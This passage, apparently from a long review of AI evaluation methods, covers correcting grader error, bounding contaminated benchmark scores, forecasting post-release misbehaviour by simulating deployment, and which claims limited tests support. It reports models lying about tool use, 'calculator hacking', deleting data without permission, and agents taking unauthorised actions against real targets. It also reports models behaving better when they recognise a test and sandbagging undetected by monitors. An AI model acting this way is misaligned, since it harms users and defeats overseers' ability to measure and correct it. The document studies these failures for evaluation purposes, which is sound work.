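Here *p* is the observed rate in *n* transcripts, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the specificity, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the sensitivity, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of labelled harmless and misbehaving transcripts. With 100 of each, uncertainty about specificity accounts for 98% of the variance in the example. Grading more transcripts would therefore hardly help, and evaluators studying a rare behaviour should label mostly harmless transcripts. The standard error of the corrected rate is 2.2 points, nearly as large as the 2.4-point bias that the correction removes.

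Published attempts show the same weakness. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of specificity rested on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Some researchers report a negative result as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. Such a zero means only that the grader flagged no more cases than its false alarms would explain, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the behaviour never occurs.

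The correction can't recover missed cases if the grader flags nothing, because the formula can't give an estimate above zero when the observed rate is zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### When the grader's error rates differ between models

Labels are expensive, so evaluators want to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even if the new model misbehaves more or less often than the old one, as long as the grader makes each kind of error at the same rate. That condition can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

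The raw scores from one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, and the true gap was well outside that interval. The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen but only 1.09 for Gemma, and guessing would give 1. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, so when the grader is weak, the correction magnifies any error in the estimated error rates.

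Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ instead starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval still excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators in this situation to weaken their claim rather than look for the estimator with the most favourable result.

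### Worst-case bounds

The 42% in the 1,000-question example comes from an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing and faulty data. He asks what the trustworthy data imply by themselves, and adds assumptions one at a time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, describes the 1995 result by Horowitz and Manski that even contaminated data can limit an average, as long as not all the data may be contaminated. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the limits are simple. If a known share *s* of the results is suspect and the success rate on the rest is *g*, the true rate θ satisfies

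$$(1-s)\,g \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; (1-s)\,g + s$$

The lower limit counts every suspect case as a failure, and the upper limit counts every one as a success. Each further assumption about the 300 leaked questions narrows the range.

| Assumption about the leaked questions | Score without the leak |
|---|---|
| None | 42–72% |
| The leak never turned a right answer into a wrong one | 42–69% |
| They are also no harder for this model than the other 700 | 60–69% |
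| Without the leak, the model would get 70–80% of them right | 63–66% |
| Without the leak, it would get exactly 75% of them right | 64.5% |

Evaluators therefore get the corrected score by assuming enough to reduce the range to one number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which a conclusion becomes less believable as its assumptions become stronger. A table like this lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept. CleanScore's sensitivity interval, which has a stated limit on the mismatch between question sets, follows the same principle.

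Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used the approach early in the pandemic, when most people had not been tested and the tests were sometimes wrong. They combined reported cases with assumptions about test accuracy and about infections among untested people. They could not determine the exact infection rate, but they concluded that it might be much higher than reported, and that the share of infected people in Italy who died was much lower than reported.

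Bounds also help with graders. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that limits on a grader's sensitivity and specificity translate into limits on the true rate. If the grader that flagged 5% of transcripts has a sensitivity between 70% and 90% and a specificity between 96% and 98%, the true misbehaviour rate lies between 1.2% and 4.4%. Unlike the single estimate of 2.6%, this range reflects the uncertainty about the grader's accuracy, and it still rules out a rate of one in a thousand.

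The main objection to worst-case bounds is that they are often too wide to use. Without further assumptions, the range is as wide as the share of results that are suspect, however large the test is. This is a particular problem for rare behaviours. If evaluators find misbehaviour in 2 of 970 readable transcripts and can't read another 30, the rate among all 1,000 lies between 0.2% and 3.2%.

The range is even wider when comparing two models, because the widths of their individual ranges add up. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for two medical treatments. Suppose 30% of the results are suspect for each of two models, which score 60% and 50% on the rest. The first model could be anywhere from 23 percentage points worse to 37 points better. These extremes occur only if one model would pass every suspect case and the other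 would fail every one. That is unlikely if the same questions leaked to both, but ruling it out requires another assumption. Extra measurements can narrow the range without that assumption. In the grading example, someone could try to recover the 30 unreadable transcripts.

These limits don't include sampling noise either. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger population, the evaluators should widen the 42–69% range by about 3 points at each end.

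### Removing the effect while the model answers

Some researchers try to stop a model from using what it memorised, so that retesting it on the same questions gives a clean score. In principle, they would then not need to know which questions leaked. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, keep the text of each question the same but slightly alter the numbers that represent it inside the model. They train a small network to choose alterations that make the model's answers resemble those of a less contaminated reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model.

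To test the method, they trained models on general instructions mixed with leaked questions, and trained a clean version of each without those questions. The results for Llama 3 8B on word-for-word leaked questions were as follows.

| Benchmark | Clean model | Contaminated model | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |

The treatment removed most of the inflation on TruthfulQA but only about half on MMLU. It lowered Llama 3's scores by 3 to 4 points on benchmarks that had not leaked. An earlier method, which switches off the parts of the model that seem to store memorised answers, lowered one model's score on clean questions by more than 25 points. Rewording the questions lowered clean scores by almost nothing, but it also removed very little of the inflation.

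Larger alterations remove more contamination but do more damage. Tripling the size of the alterations reduced the remaining inflation on MMLU from 16.5 to 3.4 points, but increased the loss on clean questions from 4.1 to 7.0 points. Chai and colleagues could see this trade-off because they had a clean model for comparison. Evaluators who need the treatment don't have such a model, so it is hard for them to know how strong the treatment should be.

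The method also needs access to the model's internals and a suitable reference model, although it still worked when up to 30% of the test questions had leaked to the reference model. The method makes a model behave more like an earlier version of itself, so it might remove real improvements along with memorised answers. The experiments provide little evidence about that risk, because the additional training used general instructions and leaked questions and was not designed to improve the tested skills.

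### Errors that cancel in the average

Researchers usually judge such methods by comparing the treated model's average score with the clean model's. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison can make a bad method look nearly perfect, because errors cancel out in the average when the treatment leaves some questions too easy and makes others too hard.

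Hou and colleagues contaminated a Llama 2 model with half of the GSM8K arithmetic questions and sampled 50 answers to every question to estimate the model's chance of solving each one. They compared these chances with the clean model's. One method they tested, LNE-blocking, came from an earlier paper by Hou and several of the same colleagues. It estimates how strongly each question is contaminated and adjusts the treatment to match.

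By the usual measure, LNE-blocking reduced the gap from 31.9 points to 2.4. But 10.4 points of remaining inflation and 8.4 points of damage partly canceled out in that average. On the measure that Hou and colleagues propose, the average error per question was 29.3 points, only slightly lower than the 32.6 points without treatment.

That last comparison depends on how the questions are weighted. Hou and colleagues group questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. They do this because the clean model rarely solves most of the questions, so a useless treatment that made the model fail everything would otherwise score well. If every question counts equally, LNE-blocking halves the average error, from 37.9 to 18.8 points. That is more than a marginal improvement, but still far from the near-perfect result that the usual measure suggests.

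Even if only the average score matters, errors that cancel on one test may not cancel on the next. Suppose a treatment always gives the model in the 1,000-question example a score of 85% on leaked questions, which is 10 points too high, and 55.7% on the others, which is 4.3 points too low. If 30% of the questions are leaked, the errors cancel and the treated score is 64.5%, which is correct. If 10% are leaked, the score is 2.9 points too low, and if 60% are leaked, it is 4.3 points too high. A correct average on one benchmark is therefore weak grounds for applying the treatment to another.

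Hou and colleagues propose a method called RailCap. When a sampled answer starts to follow the model's single most likely answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next word on that path to that of the second most likely word. It had the lowest error in all six of their comparisons, but its error was still 14 to 23 points per question. Some of this is noise, since two sets of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by 4 points per question on average. Even so, none of the methods tested corrects a contaminated model well enough for evaluators to treat its individual answers as clean.

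### Choosing a treatment

Since bounds need the fewest assumptions, evaluators should calculate them first and check whether they are enough to make the decision. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if the model in the 1,000-question example would have scored above 40% without the leak. The whole range from 42% to 69% is above 40%, so the developer must add them, and there is no need to debate reference models. Bounds are also the best choice when people who must agree on a decision don't accept the same assumptions.

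If the threshold is 62%, the bounds don't show whether the model reaches it, but a correction may. To reach 62% overall, the model would have to get at least 67% of the leaked questions right without the leak. The reference models scored 75%, so the estimate could be up to 8 points too high without changing the conclusion. Economists call the point at which a conclusion stops holding its *breakdown point*, a term that *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces to Horowitz and Manski. A correction is most justified when the distortion is large, its cause is well understood, it has been measured on closely comparable models or cases, and the conclusion survives any plausible error in that measurement. If the distortion is smaller than the error the correction would add, the evaluators should leave the score unchanged and state the possible bias.

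Discarding the leaked questions would have given 60% and wrongly put the model below the 62% threshold, because the remaining questions were harder. Discarding cases works best when the remaining ones are those that matter to the user, or when good evidence shows they are typical of the whole. A company whose own questions resemble the 700 unleaked ones should use the 60% and doesn't need to know how much the leak helped. If the mix of remaining cases differs from the original mix, reweighting can sometimes correct for this, but only if some cases of each important kind remain.

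If the threshold is 65% and the plausible range for the corrected score is 63–66%, the evaluators can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. They should then withdraw the claim that it is above or below, though they can still report the range. Withdrawing the score itself makes sense when they can't put any limit on the distortion. If they knew that at most 300 questions had leaked but not which ones, the score without the leak would still be at least 39%. If any number of questions might have leaked, it could be anywhere from 0% to 69%. METR was in a similar position with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose three time horizons were too far apart to support a single figure.

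Evaluators should decide the order of these steps, and what evidence would justify a correction, before they see the model's score. The raw and corrected scores are above the 62% threshold and the restricted score is below it, so anyone who chose between them after seeing the results could pick the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

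## How well do test results predict behaviour after release?

The coding assistant's evaluators reweighted their test results to predict a 50% success rate at the second company. The company can test all the assumptions behind that prediction at once, including any that nobody thought to write down, by using the assistant for a few months and counting the successes. A success rate near 50% wouldn't prove every assumption right, because errors can cancel out, but a rate of 30% would show that at least one was wrong.

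To compare predictions with behaviour after release fairly, evaluators have to record each prediction before they see the outcome and measure both in the same way. They also have to check whether the predictions are more accurate than a simple guess. A weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time has shown little skill in a place where 90% of days are dry, because predicting a dry day every time would be just as accurate.

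### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of misbehaviour with behaviour after release for OpenAI's own models. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

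The study covers 20 behaviours, including harassment, help with violent crime and false claims to have finished a task. It uses about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March, just before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

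This table gives three of the best GPT-5.4 forecasts and three of the worst, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
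| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low. It was far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was triple GPT-5.2's.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already tests its models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues could compare how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether the rate of each would rise or fall. Across the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

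In five cases only one method was right, and each time it was the simulation. Three of those cases concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. The evidence therefore favours the simulation for large changes, but it comes from only 13 cases, 9 of which are retrospective.

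### Comparing the forecasts with last time's rates

In a study of 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

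These figures look better than they are, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. Anyone who knows that fabricated facts are far more common than extremism can get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates in the paper's appendix, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both, but the worst error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and 5 for the repeated rates.

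Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of this comparison. For a forecast *p* and an observed rate *q*, they calculated

$$\text{loss} = -\left[q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

which is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate. The simulation had a lower loss than the repeated rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. The test therefore gives no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

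Common behaviours influence this average the most. The simulation's accurate forecast for lying about tools roughly offset its poor forecast for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

The simulation's forecast was closer than the repeated rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Repeating the previous rate necessarily gives a poor forecast for behaviours that changed a lot, and a developer doesn't know before the release which those will be. The result for the 11 behaviours shows that the simulation can detect large changes, but a developer can't use it to decide when to trust the simulation over the previous rate.

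Two corrections also affected the results. With the forecasts of 20 April, the *p*-value for the comparison with repeated rates was 0.20. The team then noticed that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this made the repeated rates more accurate, and the *p*-value rose to 0.66.

The difficult prompts don't give rates directly, so Williams and colleagues converted the results into rates using data from earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were better than the converted rates (*p* = 0.006). The *p*-value rose to 0.047 after the team fixed an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse. They don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they made the fix after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts of 6 March did not significantly beat either alternative.

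One of the forecasts that OpenAI published at release was closer to the observed rate than the forecast that replaced it. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. The improved simulation lowered the forecast to 36.5 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 63.4 per 100,000. The measurements may not be fully comparable, and one behaviour can't show whether the changes to the simulation helped in general.

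### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If *F* is the original forecast, *R* the rate in this replay and *O* the observed rate, then

$$\frac{F}{O} = \frac{F}{R}\times\frac{R}{O}$$

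*F* and *R* come from the same model and simulation, so *F*/*R* reflects only the effect of using older conversations. *R* and *O* come from the same model and kind of conversation, so *R*/*O* reflects the effect of the simulated environment. The two errors can offset each other. If the simulated environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by 40%, the forecast is only 30% too low.

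The change in conversations never distorted a GPT-5.4 forecast by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have made it at least 8 times too low. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a simulated browser or file system may not respond like a real one.

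This is encouraging for the method, since a developer can improve its simulation but can't control what users will write. But the 2.5 figure comes from one upgrade between similar chat models, and a model with new abilities could attract very different requests. Even without a new model, the rates change from week to week. For a typical behaviour, the variation during one model's deployment was larger than the difference between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's background instructions may explain part of this variation, but it still suggests that developers should use the most recent conversations.

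If the environment distorts old and new models equally, developers can also correct for the distortion. The simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But for sexual content, the same method lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the observed 110.

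### Whether the model recognises the simulation

Replayed conversations contain real users' messages, so they should have fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each GPT-5.2 transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for passages about how someone might grade or monitor it.

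| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

All three rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. When asked, the model judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork. According to a reply beneath the forum version, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes also prompt suspicion in both settings.

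This is a much closer match than conventional tests achieve, but predicting rare behaviours requires an even closer one. The bias due to suspicion can't exceed the difference between the rates of suspicion in testing and in real use. If the model mentions an alignment test in 18 of 100,000 real cases and 2.6 times as often in testing, the testing rate is about 47 in 100,000, so the bias could be up to 29 in 100,000. That is small compared with the rate for lying about tools, but more than six times GPT-5.4's observed rate for extremism. The calculation also leaves out any suspicion the model didn't write down.

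GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, but in a forecast the new model continues conversations containing another model's replies. If it detects the change in style, it may be more likely than GPT-5.2 was to identify the conversation as a test.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in a session, and each call can depend on files or websites that have changed since the session. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, such as deleted data. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions run by OpenAI's staff.

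GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and guessed which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

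The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge's instructions, so a different judge might do better. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported 42% for a similar comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Realistic sessions also don't guarantee an accurate misbehaviour rate. OpenAI has some evidence on accuracy, because replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates that roughly matched the real ones.

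For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model, so the simulation was useful outside ordinary chat. But some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast used data that a developer wouldn't have before anyone had used the model.

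### What outside auditors can do with public conversations

Only developers have recent private conversations, but anyone can use WildChat, a public set of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. If the true rate were 20 in 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

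Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes deception harder to detect. Hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found a similar overall increase, from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for cases where the model concealed its uncertainty.

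Predictions based on WildChat are least accurate for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for other behaviours. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

WildChat lets outsiders compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that also had published results from the auditing software Petri, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). But neither ranking measures what the models did after release, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect general quality more than serious misalignment. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured models from OpenAI, the company that made it. Using o3 as the judge produced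 nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An outside auditor can therefore make a forecast but can't check it without the developer's help. OpenAI could measure the error in the WildChat forecast only because it had the real conversations. If other developers published their own observed rates, auditors could find out whether WildChat predicts those models' behaviour equally well.

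### What an accurate forecast can miss

The forecast and the outcome are both rates of flagged replies, so they can agree even when the grader is wrong. If the grader misses half of all lies before and after release, a forecast that matches the measured rate will be only half the true rate. False alarms can also hide a change. If a behaviour doubles from 5 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 20 each time, the measured rate rises only from 25 to 30. Developers would need human labels to correct for these errors.

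The results also apply to only part of ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and access through other companies' software. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in the excluded conversations.

Each test covers a single reply, so it can't show what happens when a user reacts to the new model and the conversation takes a different course. Early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but such simulations may matter more for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access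 to the model.

Rare failures are harder still. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Evaluators would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. OpenAI says its experiments can only detect behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Evaluators could replay more of the conversations where a failure seems likely and then reweight the results, but this only works if the old conversations contain the situations that cause the failure.

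The method can also find behaviours nobody had listed, if they are common enough. An automated review of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, a review of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000, but they assume that the review would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. Their main evidence is that this kind of review found calculator hacking, which was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

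### Forecasts for later models

In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI called its use of simulation to forecast behaviour after release "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. It never scored those forecasts properly. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible. A developer can avoid this problem by continuing to run the old measurements until it has checked the forecasts that depend on them.

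OpenAI ran simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations and compared the results, so any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out. Four behaviours seemed to change significantly, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, but OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for making many comparisons. With 20 comparisons, chance alone could produce about two such results.

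OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 to check the simulation before the new release. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This is weak evidence that the behaviour has disappeared, given the 21-fold underestimate for GPT-5.4. The evidence would be stronger if tests showed that the improved simulation reproduces the behaviour in a model known to have it.

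OpenAI now uses this method on its strongest models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with Astra and found about half as many serious flags as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misalignment. Those real outcomes could be compared with the forecast, though customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

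So far this evidence comes from one developer that studied its own models, mostly with its own graders. An independent replication would need access to another developer's conversations from before and after a release. It should also include forecasts for models the developer decided not to release, checked against internal use where possible. If developers release models only when the forecast is reassuring, the forecasts they can check after release will include too many that were wrongly reassuring.

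## Which claims about capability and safety does a limited test support?

Developers can check a forecast of a model's behaviour only after release, and only for behaviours common enough to be counted. Before then, they have to decide from tests alone what they can claim. A flawed test can still support some claims, and which ones depends mainly on their logical form.

Suppose evaluators give a model 300 chances to delete a user's files without permission, and they know that it behaves better when it recognises a test. This behaviour undermines some claims about whether the model deletes files without permission, but not others.

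| Claim | What it needs | Effect of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The model did this | A reliable record of one run | None |
| It can do this | One sound success | None |
| It cannot do this | Failure despite a thorough attempt to bring the ability out | The model may have held back |
| It does this at most so often | Enough runs in conditions like those of real use | The limit may be too low |
| It is safer than that model | A fair comparison in those conditions | The order may be wrong if one model recognises tests more often |

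Different flaws in a test undermine different claims. If the answer to a problem had leaked, the model would still have given the right answer, but the test would not show that it can work out such answers.

### What one success proves

A limited test can show that a model did something. In 2026 AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and later found that in 10 of the runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nobody can dismiss these actions as products of an unrealistic test, because the targets were real. But 10 in 122 is not the rate for any one model, because the runs involved several.

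One success is enough to support a claim that a model can do something, provided that the model did the task without a leaked answer and the success was not a scoring error. The claim must also include the conditions that made the success possible.

Two OpenAI models took control of the protected research systems in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. However, a set-up error had given both models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore show that the models can take over this network when they start with that access, but not that they could have gained it themselves.

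Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and some standard Windows protections were off. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only under those conditions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

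### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but those failures don't set an upper limit on what it can do. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it can't would mean establishing that it would fail under all the conditions that matter, and evaluators can test only a few of them.

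A claim of inability therefore needs three kinds of support that a claim of ability doesn't:

- **Adequate elicitation.** The model must have had good prompts and tools and a large enough budget. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes which tasks agents can solve.
- **No concealed ability.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch this. That doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it does mean that a clean report from such a monitor is weak evidence.
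- **Coverage.** The tests must include the situations in which the ability would matter. A model that can't break into one network may be able to break into another.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a way to measure how well red teams (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) elicit an ability. The team first tries its procedure on a *positive control*, a model that definitely has the ability. Suppose the team brings out the ability in 90% of attempts on such models, and wrongly reports it in 10% of attempts on models that lack it. A failure with a new model is then nine times as likely if the model lacks the ability (90%) as if it has it (10%). If the team succeeds in only 20% of attempts on capable models, the ratio is 90 to 80, and a failure is almost no evidence that the new model lacks the ability.

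An attempt here is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt. The calculation also assumes that a hidden ability would be no harder to find in the new model than it was in the positive control. Kaur notes that developers often build suitable control models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them.

### The Evaluation Differential

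Claims about how often a model misbehaves are the most exposed to differences between tests and real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues built a framework around one such difference, which they call the *Evaluation Differential*:

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

*P*<sub>T</sub> is the rate of a behaviour on a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the rate on the same tasks in contexts like ordinary use. A context is everything around the task, including the background instructions, the tools and any sign that someone is grading. Evaluators have to score both sets of results the same way. For the earlier hypothetical model that misbehaved in 6% of test cases and 10% of real ones, the differential, *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>, is −4 points.

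A test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognize it as a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AISI research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy differed by 24 points on AISI's scale depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test with only one kind of message would give a misleading rate for the other.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't show the differential. For example, on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, model A might always refuse in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while model B refuses half the time in both. If half the cases come from each kind of context, both models score 50%, although the differential is 100 points for A and zero for B. More runs would only measure the same 50% more precisely.

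The proof applies to evaluations that mix the two contexts and report one number. Evaluators who reported the two averages separately would see the difference. Most real tests have a worse problem, because all their contexts are test-like. Model A would score 100% on such a test and look much safer than Model B.

The framework sorts claims into four classes:

| Class | Typical case | What remains of the claim |
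|---|---|---|
| Stable | The behaviour occurred in the test, or the test is known to make it more common than in use | The existence claim, or an upper limit on the rate in use |
| Degraded | The test rate serves as an estimate of the rate in use, but the two differ | A range or a one-sided limit |
| Inverted | The test rate meets a safety limit, but the differential implies that the rate in use doesn't | A claim about the test only |
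| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim until someone can |

The paper's numerical example concerns the inverted class. A model schemes in 5% of test cases, and a developer wants to claim that it schemes in at most 10% of cases in use. Other evidence puts the differential at −20 points. The rate in use is then

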